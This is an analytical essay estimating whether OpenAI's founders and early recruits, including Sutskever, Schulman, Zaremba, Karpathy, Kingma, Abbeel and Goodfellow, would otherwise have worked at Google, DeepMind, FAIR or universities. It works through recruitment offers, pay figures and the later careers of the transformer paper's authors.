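Google's $6 million offer to Sutskever was very large even for that market. In a February 2016 email, Brockman wrote that Ian Goodfellow, whom he considered the best person on Google Brain, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. The offer to Sutskever was nearly eight times that. The same email gives some support to the $6 million figure, which could have grown over ten years of retelling. Brockman was worried about what would happen to Goodfellow's recruitment "if/when Google starts throwing around the numbers they threw at Ilya". He gave no amount, but he was writing privately, ten weeks after the event, to a donor who had followed the recruitment closely, and he took it for granted that Google's bid for Sutskever had been far out of the ordinary.

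OpenAI did not pay Sutskever on its standard scale either. Brockman's email lists him as one of three "special cases", along with Brockman and Trevor Blackwell. Cade Metz found in the nonprofit's tax filing that OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, including a signing bonus. Six million is about three times as much, which fits what Sutskever told Metz in 2018, that he had turned down offers worth multiples of what he accepted. On these figures he gave up around $4 million in the first year, and probably more in a year without a signing bonus.

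His stake in OpenAI is now worth about $7 billion, more than a thousand times the annual pay he turned down at Google. *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that he confirmed the figure when Musk's lawyer asked about it. The stake can't explain his choice, because in 2015 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give anyone. It does give him a financial interest in the outcome of the trial at which he testified, but OpenAI's defence did not depend on the size of Google's bid, and he had given Metz much the same account eight years earlier.

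Since the $6 million was a counteroffer, Google would almost certainly have paid Sutskever less if OpenAI had never existed. But Google was willing to pay that much to keep him, so it would still have wanted him to stay.

### Musk, Hassabis and Larry Page

Musk has named different rivals in his accounts of recruiting Sutskever. In a November 2023 podcast interview, reported in *What Elon Musk has said about Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023), he described competing mostly with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind. Musk said that Hassabis was trying to convince Sutskever that Google was the best place for him, and that Sutskever "went back and forth". He called it one of the toughest recruiting battles he had ever had. In court in 2026, he said instead that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had repeatedly tried to get Sutskever to stay, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways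 from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026).

The two versions are compatible, since all three men may have taken part. Musk also says that recruiting Sutskever ended his friendship with Page, who, he testified, "refused to speak to me ever again". By his account, the two had already argued about AI safety when he stayed at Page's house, and Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about machines. AIChief noted at the time of the testimony that Page had made no public statement about it.

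Musk stood to gain from this story when he told it in court, because he was arguing that OpenAI would not exist without him. The 2023 version is more credible because he told it before the lawsuit, although he was already attacking OpenAI in public. In that interview he guessed that Google had employed two-thirds of the world's AI researchers. That is hard to believe, because many of the field's best people were still in universities, and it suggests that his memory for proportions is perhaps not very reliable.

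The emails confirm only part of Musk's account. They show that he cared a great deal about recruiting Sutskever, but not whose persuasion worked. On the morning of the decision, Musk was asking Altman for news, and Altman reported the answer. Musk's involvement was also not purely an advantage in recruiting. Brockman testified that it repelled researchers as often as it attracted them, Electrek reported, while Altman said on a podcast in 2023 that Musk had been a "talent magnet". Neither was speaking specifically about Sutskever.

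Google's role matters more here than Musk's. If even one of Google's founders spent time trying to keep Sutskever, a research scientist in his third year there, the company would also have made some effort to keep him if any other employer had tried to hire him.

### Four places he might have worked instead

By far the most likely outcome is that Sutskever would have stayed at Google Brain. He already worked there, liked the job, and thought the group was doing well. Nothing he has said suggests he was looking to leave before Altman and Musk approached him.

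DeepMind is the next possibility. The trial blog says the $6 million was for working there, and Musk remembers Hassabis as the main rival. But Google owned both laboratories, so it would have had little reason to offer one of its own researchers several million dollars a year to change groups unless he was about to leave the company. DeepMind's approach therefore looks like a response to OpenAI and might not have happened without it. Sutskever could still have moved there later for the work. The difference is unimportant for estimating *p*, because he would have been a frontier researcher at either laboratory.

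A university post would have made Sutskever an added researcher under the narrow definition. The usual argument against this possibility is money, and Metz wrote that universities could never match what companies paid. That argument is weaker for Sutskever than for almost anyone, since he turned down millions. He also cared less about Google's machines than one might suppose. In February 2016 he wrote to Musk that top people produce the powerful ideas, and that massive clusters of computers, though well worth having, "play a less important role". That view is compatible with working at a university, as is his remark to the Toronto interviewer that he did not want OpenAI to be insulated in an inward-looking organisation.

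Sutskever had tried academic life after his doctorate and quickly left it for Google. There is no sign that he looked for a faculty job in 2015, or that a university tried to recruit him. If he wanted to work with top researchers, Google had many, including Hinton.

Starting his own company is the most interesting of the four possibilities, because Sutskever founded companies both before and after OpenAI. The first, DNNresearch, founded in 2012, shows that he was willing to start one. But it consisted of a professor and two students, and Google bought it and hired all three within a few months, so in effect it was a way for them to take jobs together.

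Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a much more serious company. Rachel Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that he left OpenAI that May, six months after he had helped to remove Altman as chief executive and then voted to bring him back. He later said he had a big new vision that seemed better suited to a new company. By the end of the year he had raised $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Calcalist reported that Meta, Facebook's parent company, tried to buy the business in 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion, and that he refused. His decision seems to resemble the one he made in 2015, when he also turned down a fortune from a very large company in favor of something small and new.

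Without OpenAI, Sutskever is unlikely to have raised the money, hired the staff and opened a laboratory of his own by the end of 2016. The advantages he had in 2024 came from OpenAI. He had spent more than eight years helping to build it from nothing, it had given him the reputation that let him raise a billion dollars without a product, and his stake in it had made him rich enough to ignore Meta. In 2015 he was a successful researcher in his third year at Google, and he found it extremely difficult to join even a start-up that other people had organised and paid for.

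In a fifth case, Musk or Altman founds some other kind of laboratory, and Sutskever might well have joined it. At the trial he denied promising Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and said that its mission was "larger than the structure". His $7 billion stake in OpenAI, which had since changed its structure, may have influenced this recollection. But if he felt even roughly this way in 2015, a for-profit laboratory with the same colleagues and aim could also have tempted him.

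In the world with no new laboratory, a reasonable estimate for the end of 2016 is a chance of about 0.9 that he would still have been at Google Brain and 0.05 that he would have been at DeepMind or FAIR. That makes

*p* ≈ 0.95,

and leaves 0.05 for a university, a company outside the frontier or something nobody has thought of. These numbers are judgements, and someone who put *p* at 0.9 or 0.98 would not be unreasonable. Either way, OpenAI moved him. It did not make him a frontier researcher.

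### Whether the others came because he did

Musk said in 2023 that recruiting Sutskever was "really the linchpin for OpenAI being successful". His remark was about OpenAI's success, and OpenAI could have been founded without Sutskever and then failed. People often take Musk to be making the stronger claim that the rest of the team came because of Sutskever and that OpenAI would not have existed without him.

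Altman expected Sutskever to attract others. Dalton Caldwell, an investor at Y Combinator, remembers Altman calling him one of the most respected researchers in the world and saying that he would bring in a lot of top talent. Caldwell's recollection appears in an AIPressRoom article that dates the recruitment to 2014, a year too early, so the article is not reliable for exact dates. The idea was ordinary in the industry. Chris Nicholson, who ran the AI start-up Skymind, told Cade Metz in 2018 that a company hiring a star is also "hiring everyone they attract". If OpenAI reasoned the same way, some of the $1.9 million paid for Sutskever's ability to attract other researchers. That would also explain why he was the only researcher the founders wanted on the first board.

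All of this is evidence that the founders hoped Sutskever would draw in other recruits. A recruit's statement from the time would help show that he did, but the emails from the weeks before the launch contain none. The order of events also fits the claim poorly. Brockman was sending out offer letters in November, and on the morning of 11 December Musk asked by name whether Sutskever had accepted. If the others had been waiting for Sutskever's decision, Altman would have been unsure of the whole team that morning, rather than mainly of him.

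They may, however, have committed themselves expecting him to join, even though he hadn't promised to. He was discussing names with Brockman, and people who dealt with the two of them could easily have taken him for a member of the team.

The coordination problem behind the Napa day helps to show what would have followed if he had stayed at Google. In the earlier version of it every colleague counted the same. Suppose now that Sutskever counts for as much as *m* ordinary colleagues. Each of the other eight founding members then had colleagues worth 7 + *m* with him and 7 without him. Write *c* for the least that a given recruit needs before OpenAI beats the best alternative job. Sutskever's choice settles that recruit's choice directly if

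7 < *c* ≤ 7 + *m*.

If only a few such people drop out, all the other recruits can follow. Suppose *m* is 3 and the eight recruits have these invented values of *c*: 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8 and 9. With Sutskever, everyone has colleagues worth 10, so everyone joins. Without him, everyone has colleagues worth 7, so the two who need 8 and 9 drop out. They are the only two who needed Sutskever in particular. The remaining six have five colleagues each, so the one who needs 6 leaves. The remaining five have four colleagues each, so the two who need 5 leave. The last three have two colleagues each, which is enough for only one of them, and that person leaves too once the other two have gone.

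If the six lower values were changed to 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, the same two people would drop out, the other six would be content with one another, and OpenAI would open with six people instead of nine.

The second list is probably nearer the truth. Brockman had already left Stripe and was working on the project full time, so he needed little persuading. Several others had good offers elsewhere but had not withdrawn by the last morning, when Sutskever was still undecided. Musk was willing to spend whatever it took on a substitute, and Goodfellow did join in March. On the other hand, Wang reported Altman's testimony that he almost did not start OpenAI because Google seemed so hopelessly far ahead. Losing the one senior researcher he was about to hire from Google would probably have discouraged him further.

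A refusal by Sutskever on 11 December would have come too late to stop the launch, but if DeepMind's bids came the next day, they would have reached a team that had just lost its research director. A refusal in September would have done more harm, because Brockman would have had to approach everyone else without being able to mention Sutskever. In that case, OpenAI seems more likely to have opened smaller or some months late than not to have opened at all, but the evidence is too thin to rule out a collapse of the project.

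Even if the founding depended on Sutskever, the other researchers would have had the same alternative jobs whether the laboratory failed for lack of him or for lack of money. His role would change only who can claim credit for moving them. If OpenAI needed both Musk's money and Sutskever's name, each man can truthfully say that it would not have existed without him, but adding their claims together would count the same researchers twice.

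The linchpin story leaves out another way that Sutskever's pull on other researchers affects where they would have worked. Without OpenAI, he would very probably have been at Google Brain, and a graduating student who wanted above all to work with him would have had a strong reason to go to Google. The stronger the case that people followed him to OpenAI, the more likely it is that some of them would have followed him to Google instead, if it had made them an offer.

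## Recruits who came from universities or had offers from other labs

Four of OpenAI's nine founding members were finishing doctorates when they joined: John Schulman at Berkeley, Wojciech Zaremba at New York University (NYU), Andrej Karpathy at Stanford and Durk Kingma in Amsterdam. Doctoral students leave when they finish, if not before, and many never take another university job, so OpenAI did not necessarily take these four from academia. Whether it added them to the frontier labs' workforce depends on where they would have gone next.

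On the afternoon of OpenAI's launch, Musk advised the new staff to look for recruits who were "obviously brilliant" but had not finished a graduate or even an undergraduate degree. "Better to have them join before they achieve a breakthrough," he wrote in the message, which is included in *OpenAI Email Archives*. He seems to have expected that other employers would compete for them after a breakthrough.

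By 2015, companies were already the most common destination for people with new doctorates in AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) reports that 44.4% of those who graduated from North American universities in 2010 went into industry and 42.1% into academia. In 2019, the shares were 65.7% and 23.7%. If both changed at a steady rate, about 56% of the 2015 graduates went into industry and 32% into academia.

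Those percentages are only a starting point for estimating where the four founders would have worked. "Industry" includes much ordinary product work, which does not count as frontier research. "Academia" includes short postdoctoral posts, like the one at Stanford that Sutskever soon left for Google. The four were also much more sought after than the average graduate, and we know roughly what another lab was willing to pay two of them.

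### The offers to Schulman and Zaremba

Schulman went to Berkeley to study neuroscience and switched to computer science after a spell in the roboticist Pieter Abbeel's lab, where he worked on getting a robot to tie knots. He found that every demonstration took a lot of task-specific engineering, and he came to think that robots should learn by trial and error, using deep networks. DeepMind had a team working on this approach, called deep reinforcement learning.

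In February 2016, Brockman emailed Musk for advice on pay and noted that DeepMind had offered Schulman $250,000 a year "all-in", and that Schulman thought he could easily get $300,000. DeepMind's offer was less than the $275,000 salary OpenAI was by then paying its founding team, even before counting their stock. It was not a massive counteroffer, and DeepMind would probably have made it in the ordinary course of hiring even if OpenAI had never existed.

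Schulman's reason for choosing OpenAI also fits DeepMind quite well. He told Manke, of Berkeley's news service, that talking about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in nearly every area, seemed crazy in 2015. He wanted to work at a place "where that was acceptable to talk about". DeepMind had been pursuing general AI since 2010, so without OpenAI it would have been the obvious place for him. The main drawback may have been its location in London, since Schulman had spent his student years in California. If that had put him off, he could have gone to Google Brain, a short drive from Berkeley.

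Zaremba's offer was five times as large but much less definite. Brockman wrote that FAIR had "verbally offered" Zaremba about $1.25 million a year, but noted that there was no concrete letter. In *Alumni Q&A with Wojciech Zaremba, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, a profile by Zaremba's old university, Ward writes that Zaremba turned down jobs at both Google and Facebook, where he had been an intern. He had started his doctorate only in September 2013.

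FAIR would hardly have paid a student $1.25 million in normal times. Zaremba said in April 2016 that companies had offered him two or three times his market value while OpenAI was coming together. If FAIR's bid was one of those he meant, his market value was between

$1,250,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $417,000 and $1,250,000 ÷ 2 = $625,000

a year. That is still around twice what DeepMind offered Schulman. FAIR was also a natural employer for him, because Yann LeCun, who ran it, was a professor at NYU.

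The extra money may even have made the job less attractive. Zaremba said the size of the offers put him off because he felt they were meant at least as much to stop OpenAI from forming as to hire him. Without OpenAI, he would have had no reason to suspect this and might have accepted half as much.

### From an offer to an employer

It is natural to go straight from "DeepMind made Schulman an offer" to "without OpenAI, Schulman would have worked at DeepMind". The argument needs four premises:

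1. Another frontier lab offered the recruit a research job.
2. That lab, or one like it, would also have made an offer if OpenAI had never existed.
3. The recruit would then have preferred a job at a frontier lab to everything else available.
4. The recruit would have started by the year in question and would still have been there.

If all four are true, the recruit is a relocated researcher. We can conclude this without knowing which lab the recruit would have joined, so it doesn't matter whether Schulman would have been unwilling to work in London.

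Brockman is the source for the first premise in both cases, and he was repeating what he had heard. He had little reason to invent the figures. Schulman and Zaremba already worked for him, so they were no longer bargaining over whether to join. The evidence for Zaremba is weaker because it lacks a letter, and a manager can mention a figure in conversation that the company would never approve. But even if FAIR had settled on a much lower sum, it would still have been offering him a job.

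The second premise faces the objection that some companies bid only because OpenAI existed. Competition from a rival usually affects how much a lab offers more than whether it makes an offer. But a company that wants to stop a rival from opening has a reason to bid for anyone whose absence would hurt the rival, including people it would never otherwise have hired. A counteroffer from December 2015 is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the company would have hired the person if OpenAI had never been founded. Zaremba's case is stronger because Google and Facebook had both taken him on as an intern before OpenAI existed. Schulman's is stronger because his offer was modest, which suggests that it wasn't an attempt to stop OpenAI from opening.

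The third premise is harder to defend, because an offer does not show that the recruit would have accepted it. Suppose Zaremba could choose between OpenAI (O), FAIR (F) and a university (U), and write ≻ for "he prefers". By choosing OpenAI, he revealed that

O ≻ F and O ≻ U.

We know from his choice that he liked OpenAI best, but not whether he preferred Facebook to a university. Someone who joined OpenAI because it had no products to sell might have preferred a university to Facebook for the same reason.

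We also can't assume that researchers went wherever the money was. Brockman told Musk that Apple was "a bit desperate" and was offering people $550,000 in cash, presumably with stock on top, but added, "I don't think anyone good is saying yes." Apple's cash alone was more than twice DeepMind's whole offer to Schulman. If Brockman was right, good researchers were turning Apple down because they did not want to work there, and we could infer very little from a large Apple offer about where its recipient would have gone.

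However, what the founders liked about OpenAI is not clear evidence that they would otherwise have chosen a university. They wanted first-rate colleagues and freedom to do research, and the corporate labs of 2015 offered much of both and published their results. OpenAI also paid them as an industrial employer would. Schulman told Manke that he "wanted to do research in AI", which a professor can also do, but neither he nor Zaremba mentions looking for a faculty job in his account of joining.

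One can put rough numbers on this. Let *q* be the chance that at least one frontier lab would have offered the recruit a research job without OpenAI, and *a* the chance that the recruit would then have accepted one and been there at the end of 2016. Then

*p* = *q* × *a*.

For Schulman, *q* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.9 give a *p* of about 0.85. For Zaremba, whom two large companies tried to recruit, *q* = 0.98 and *a* = 0.92 give a *p* of about 0.9. Almost all the doubt about *q* concerns how the labs behaved, and the surviving offers are evidence of that. The value of *a* is less certain, and offer letters can't settle it.

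### Tulloch, who stayed at Facebook

We can observe the alternative for only one person, Andrew Tulloch. He was working at Facebook in February 2016, when Brockman wrote that Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" to OpenAI. He was earning $800,000 a year, much of it in stock that he would receive only if he stayed. OpenAI's standard salary and bonus together came to less than two-fifths of that, though Musk was willing to pay more.

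Tulloch stayed at Facebook. According to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, he spent 11 years at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, and left for OpenAI in 2023. OpenAI therefore got him seven years later, and in the meantime he did work that would count as frontier research. For *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), he, Goyal, Dollár, Girshick and five other colleagues at Facebook trained a standard image-recognition network in an hour by spreading the work across 256 processors.

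Tulloch turned OpenAI down in 2016 and stayed at Facebook for another seven years. Had he accepted, anyone estimating his *p* would have had to guess how long he would have stayed. His case supports a high *p* for recruits who already had a good research job at a large company. It is weaker evidence about the students, who had no job to stay in and no stock to lose. His case may also be unrepresentative because people who refused OpenAI probably liked their existing jobs more than those who accepted, so the ones who left might not have stayed as long as he did.

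His later career shows why a single refusal shouldn't be given too much weight. After OpenAI he co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. In 2025 Meta tried to hire him back. The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch* puts the reported offer at up to $1.5 billion over six years, a figure that Meta called "ridiculous". He turned it down but joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported the following September that he was leaving. The Wall Street Journal named Anthropic as his next employer, according to The Next Web's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*.

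Tulloch at first refused to return to Meta, then went back within months. Zaremba, who turned down FAIR in December 2015, might similarly have accepted in the spring of 2016, with his thesis nearly done and no OpenAI to join.

### Karpathy and Kingma

Brockman's list contains no rival offer for Karpathy or Kingma, so we have to infer their alternatives from where they had worked before and where they went later.

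Karpathy's personal website, *Andrej Karpathy*, lists internships at three parts of Google: Google Brain in 2011, Google Research in 2013 and DeepMind's deep reinforcement learning team in 2015. The last ended only months before OpenAI opened. The first two involved learning from large collections of video, which was close to his doctoral work on computer vision, so people at both labs knew what he could do. Very likely, at least one of those two labs would have wanted to hire him.

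He also had an unusually good reason to stay in a university. While still a student, he designed Stanford's first deep-learning course and was its main instructor. The course grew from 150 students in 2015 to 750 in 2017. He evidently stayed interested in teaching, and has made educational videos about AI since 2024.

A rough estimate can start from the 2015 graduates, for whom the odds of academia against industry were 32 to 56. As a guess, suppose that students bound for industry were four times as likely as those bound for academia to spend three internships at one company. The odds for someone with Karpathy's record then fall to 8 to 56, a one-in-eight chance that he would have stayed in academia. Allowing a little more for his teaching gives about 0.15. Another 0.1 should go to start-ups and companies outside the frontier, which leaves a *p* of 0.75.

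The second of those allowances comes partly from Karpathy's move to Tesla, which was reported on 21 June 2017, according to the references in WordDisk's *Andrej Karpathy*. As director of AI, he led the computer vision team for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, until 2022. The move shows that he was willing to leave research to work on a product, but it is poor evidence that Tesla would have hired him in 2015. Musk ran Tesla and sat on OpenAI's board, and Metz remarked that he was in essence "poaching his own talent". Without OpenAI, Musk might never have got to know Karpathy's work so well. Karpathy returned to OpenAI in 2023 for about a year, and in May 2026 he joined the Anthropic team that handles its largest training runs, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). By then almost anyone in the field would have hired him, so these later jobs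 are little evidence of where he would have worked in 2015.

Schulman's later moves have the same weakness as evidence. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and, as Fortune (2025) reported, joined Murati's start-up about five months later. He chose a new laboratory both times, but in 2015 OpenAI was the only new one available.

Kingma's next employer, Google, is more informative, because it already existed in 2015 and already knew him. *Durk Kingma*, a copy of his homepage, lists summers at DeepMind in 2014 and 2015 and a Google doctoral fellowship won in 2015. After OpenAI he joined Google Brain, in July 2018 according to Stackforce's *Durk Kingma*, a copied career profile, and stayed there and at the merged Google DeepMind until 2024. Google also had good reason to want him before OpenAI added to his reputation, because he had already published his two best-known pieces of work: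 Adam, a method for adjusting a network's settings during training, and the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new data resembling its examples.

The main uncertainty is when Kingma would have joined Google. He began his doctorate in 2013, and his entry in the University of Amsterdam's register, *D.P. Kingma, 1983*, dates the degree to 25 October 2017, nearly two years after he joined OpenAI. Without OpenAI, he might have stayed in Amsterdam until then and joined Google at the end of 2017 or early in 2018. Two summers at DeepMind had not persuaded him to give up his studies. But OpenAI persuaded him to take a full-time job and finish his thesis alongside it, and DeepMind could have offered the same arrangement.

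These two outcomes seem about equally likely, so his *p* is roughly 0.5 at the end of 2016 and 0.9 at the end of 2018. Of the four students, he is the most likely to have joined a frontier lab earlier because of OpenAI, by about two years if he would otherwise have finished his degree first.

### Abbeel's leave from Berkeley

Unlike his former student Schulman, Abbeel had as his alternative a job he already held, the Berkeley professorship from which he was on leave. Metz found in OpenAI's tax filing that it paid Abbeel $425,000 in 2016, though he joined only in June. That figure includes a signing bonus, so one can't simply scale it up to a full year, but a university could not have matched it.

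Abbeel was on leave from Berkeley and had not resigned, so he evidently wanted to be able to return. If OpenAI had never existed, he would very probably have been teaching and running his robotics laboratory there at the end of 2016. Companies did hire professors, as Google had hired Geoffrey Hinton, so a *p* of 0.1 seems fair. Abbeel is therefore an added researcher under the narrow definition.

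Abbeel was already doing the kind of research that the frontier labs valued. DeepMind tried to hire Schulman because of work done in Abbeel's group. OpenAI gave Abbeel more money and different colleagues, and the frontier labs gained a researcher who was already working in science. In 2017 he and two other OpenAI researchers left to found Embodied Intelligence, a robotics company, and he later returned to OpenAI only as a part-time adviser. He might also have started a company from Berkeley, so a further 0.1 at the end of 2016 allows for that.

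Some later recruits resembled Abbeel more than they resembled the founding students. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Zellers describes going through the academic job market, turning down every offer and joining OpenAI instead, a decision that "felt like a U-turn" at the time. Zellers gives two reasons for it: the research itself and the attractions of San Francisco for a couple. Another laboratory in the city might have satisfied both, so Zellers would not necessarily have gone to a university without OpenAI, though that is the natural guess.

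### How many would have stayed in a university

The table shows where each of the five would probably have been at the end of 2016 if no new laboratory had been founded. The estimates are judgements, and any of them could reasonably be 0.1 higher or lower.

| | Another frontier lab (*p*) | University | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulman | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Zaremba | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
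| Karpathy | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Kingma | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Abbeel | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Total | 3.10 | 1.55 | 0.35 |

For the four students, the university column adds up to 0.75, or 19% of them. That is well below the 32% estimated for 2015 graduates in general, as expected for people the companies already knew. More than half of the 0.75 is the chance that Kingma would have finished his doctorate first. The expected number who would have stayed in universities for a longer career is much smaller, perhaps a third of one student.

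At the end of 2016 all five were at OpenAI, so it had added

5 − 3.10 = 1.90

researchers to the frontier labs, before counting anyone whom the other labs hired instead. Nearly half of that is Abbeel.

The sum is very different two years later. By the end of 2018, Schulman and Zaremba were still at OpenAI and Kingma was at Google Brain, but Karpathy was at Tesla and Abbeel was running a start-up, so only three of the five were still frontier researchers. Suppose that without OpenAI, *p* at that date would have been 0.85 each for Schulman and Zaremba, 0.7 for Karpathy, 0.9 for Kingma and 0.1 for Abbeel. These values add up to 3.4, so on these figures the frontier labs had slightly fewer of the five than they would have had without OpenAI.

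Abbeel and Karpathy account for most of the change since 2016, in nearly equal parts, because both had left frontier research. The total falls below zero only if Karpathy would not have gone to Tesla anyway. If Musk would have hired him regardless, his *p* for 2018 falls to nearly zero and the total becomes slightly positive. But if he met Musk through OpenAI and would otherwise have stayed at Google, OpenAI's founding took him out of frontier research for five years.

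## How long Google would have kept its researchers

Whether OpenAI deprived the frontier labs of five years of Karpathy's work depends on how long he would otherwise have stayed at Google. The same question applies to every recruit whose best alternative was a job there. The chance that a researcher would still be at Google falls each year, and the careers of people who did work there give some idea of how fast.

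### Goodfellow's eleven months at OpenAI

Ian Goodfellow left Google for OpenAI and later went back. He had earned his doctorate in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio and was known for inventing generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another tries to detect them. In February 2016 Brockman, who was about to make him an offer, warned Musk that "Google will fight for him". In the same message, included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Brockman wrote that Goodfellow was not mainly concerned with money but wanted to be sure he could buy a house in the Bay Area.

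OpenAI hired Goodfellow in March 2016 and paid him more than $800,000 that year, including a signing bonus, as Metz found in its tax filing. Brockman had planned to give him the same terms as the founding team, whose salary was $275,000. Ten months of that salary comes to at most $230,000, so at least $570,000 must have come from the signing bonus or some other exception to those terms. Goodfellow's Google pay was $765,000 in cash and stock for a full year, so he does not seem to have taken a pay cut in 2016, unless Google offered him much more to stay.

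Goodfellow returned to Google after 11 months at OpenAI. His return is better evidence of where he would otherwise have worked than a counteroffer would be. Zaremba's choice of OpenAI left his second preference unknown, but in early 2017 Goodfellow could presumably have stayed at OpenAI or found a university post, and he chose Google over both. Google was also willing to employ him more than a year after OpenAI opened, when hiring him could no longer stop the launch. Without OpenAI, he would therefore very likely have been at Google at the end of 2016, and a *p* of 0.95 or a little more seems right.

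His return does not show that he would have stayed at Google throughout. He may have learned at OpenAI that he preferred Google, or Google may have offered him a better job than the one he had left. People who return to an old employer also probably liked it more than people who, like Sutskever, never go back.

Goodfellow left Google again in 2019 to direct machine learning in a special-projects group at Apple. He had chosen Google twice, after his doctorate and after OpenAI, and stayed about two years the second time. In 2022 he resigned from Apple over its plan to bring staff back to the office and joined DeepMind. OpenAI therefore took him away from Google for less than a year, and he might well have made his later moves without it.

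### The eight transformer authors

One person's career is too little evidence to estimate how long researchers stayed at Google. Ideally, a comparison would follow everyone who worked at Google Brain in December 2015, year by year. A small substitute is the eight people who wrote *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017, because reporters have followed all of their careers. The paper introduced the transformer, a network design that processes all the words of a passage at once and weighs how much each matters to the others. ChatGPT and almost every other large language model (software that learns to write from huge amounts of text) use some version of it.

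| Author | Left Google | Next employer or company |
|---|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | February 2017 | Near, his own company, which built a blockchain |
| Aidan Gomez | September 2019 | Cohere, a language-model start-up |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Mid-2021 | Inceptive, which designs mRNA with neural networks |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Mid-2021 | OpenAI |
| Noam Shazeer | October 2021 | Character.AI, a chatbot start-up |
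| Ashish Vaswani | Late 2021 | Adept, which built AI assistants for office work |
| Niki Parmar | Late 2021 | Adept |
| Llion Jones | July or August 2023 | Sakana AI, a research start-up in Tokyo |

Sources differ only slightly on when Jones left Google. He said in July that he would leave later that month, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Researcher Who Helped Write Landmark Paper Is Leaving Google* (2023), but Silicon UK's *Influential Google Researcher Leaves To Co-Found ‘Sakana AI’* puts his departure in August.

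Seven of the eight had left before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Only Kaiser went straight to OpenAI. Counting from the paper's publication in June 2017, the share still at Google was

6 ÷ 8 = 75% after three years and 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5% after five.

Two of the eight may not belong in the group, because neither was a settled Google employee in the summer of 2017. Polosukhin had already left when the paper came out, and Gomez worked on it as an intern. Of the other six, all were still at Google after three years and one was after five.

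The departures were also bunched together. If the whole group had kept leaving at the rate of the first three years, 62% (0.75 to the power of 5/3) would have remained after five. Instead, five people left in about six months of 2021. Vaswani and Parmar started a company together, so their departures were one decision. Losing a good colleague also makes a laboratory less attractive to those who remain, much as the prospect of good colleagues had drawn people to OpenAI after Napa. Because these eight careers were so dependent on one another, they are weaker evidence of how long Google would have kept its researchers than eight independent careers would be.

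The authors may also have been unusually likely to leave. Their paper became famous, and by 2021 investors would fund almost anything they proposed. The same was true of some of OpenAI's recruits, but an ordinary member of Google Brain had fewer opportunities elsewhere and probably stayed longer.

### Whether OpenAI caused the departures

The main objection to this comparison is that OpenAI existed when the eight were making their career choices. It could hire them, and its results helped persuade investors that a small company could build large language models. Without OpenAI, more of the eight might have stayed at Google, in which case their record exaggerates how quickly Google would have lost people.

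Seven of the eight left before ChatGPT was released, so it can't have caused their departures. *A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta* (Kahn, 2022) described the new companies in July 2022, four months before the release. Adept had already raised $65 million, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind, had also left to start Inflection. Jones, the eighth author, left after the release and told Bloomberg that it felt like "good timing to build something new," which suggests that the boom affected his decision.

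But the dates do not rule out that OpenAI's earlier work influenced the departures. OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors, in 2020, and all five departures in 2021 came about a year or more later. Four of the five people who left had some connection with OpenAI. Kaiser went to work there. Shazeer co-founded Character.AI to compete with OpenAI, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Vaswani and Parmar started Adept with David Luan, who had earlier led engineering at OpenAI. Only Uszkoreit, who went into biotechnology, has no obvious connection.

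As a rough upper limit, five of the eight (62.5%) would still have been at Google after five years if those four had all stayed until at least June 2022. That is almost exactly the share expected from the departure rate of the first three years. Without OpenAI, the share would probably have been between 12.5% and 62.5%.

The reasons the authors gave for leaving are a better guide to where in that range the answer falls, because they were mostly complaints about Google. Parmar told Kahn that Google set up its AI research to improve existing products rather than create new kinds of product. Futurism, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported that Shazeer left after Google cited safety concerns in refusing to release a chatbot called Meena. Jones, who had been at Google almost 12 years, said the company's size was keeping him from the work he wanted to do and blamed "big company-itis" in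 a CNBC interview reprinted in Newsio's *Google A.I. researcher says he left to build a startup* (2023).

Google would have been just as large and bureaucratic without OpenAI, and with one fewer competitor it might have been even slower to release a chatbot. Researchers would probably still have wanted to leave in 2021. But OpenAI made it easier for them to raise money or find another laboratory doing the same work. Without it, some of the departures would have come later and a few might not have happened.

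OpenAI also gave Google a reason to treat its researchers better. Without a rival trying to hire Goodfellow or Sutskever, Google could have paid them less and listened less to what they wanted. This weakens the objection, because worse treatment would have given researchers more reason to leave, although in 2021 the new opportunities outside Google probably mattered more.

### Departures up to August 2026

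Leaving Google was not always permanent. Shazeer returned in August 2024 to work on its Gemini models, bringing his co-founder Daniel de Freitas and 30 members of Character.AI's research team. As part of the deal, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology. It would hardly have paid so much if ChatGPT had not alarmed it, so his return is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI.

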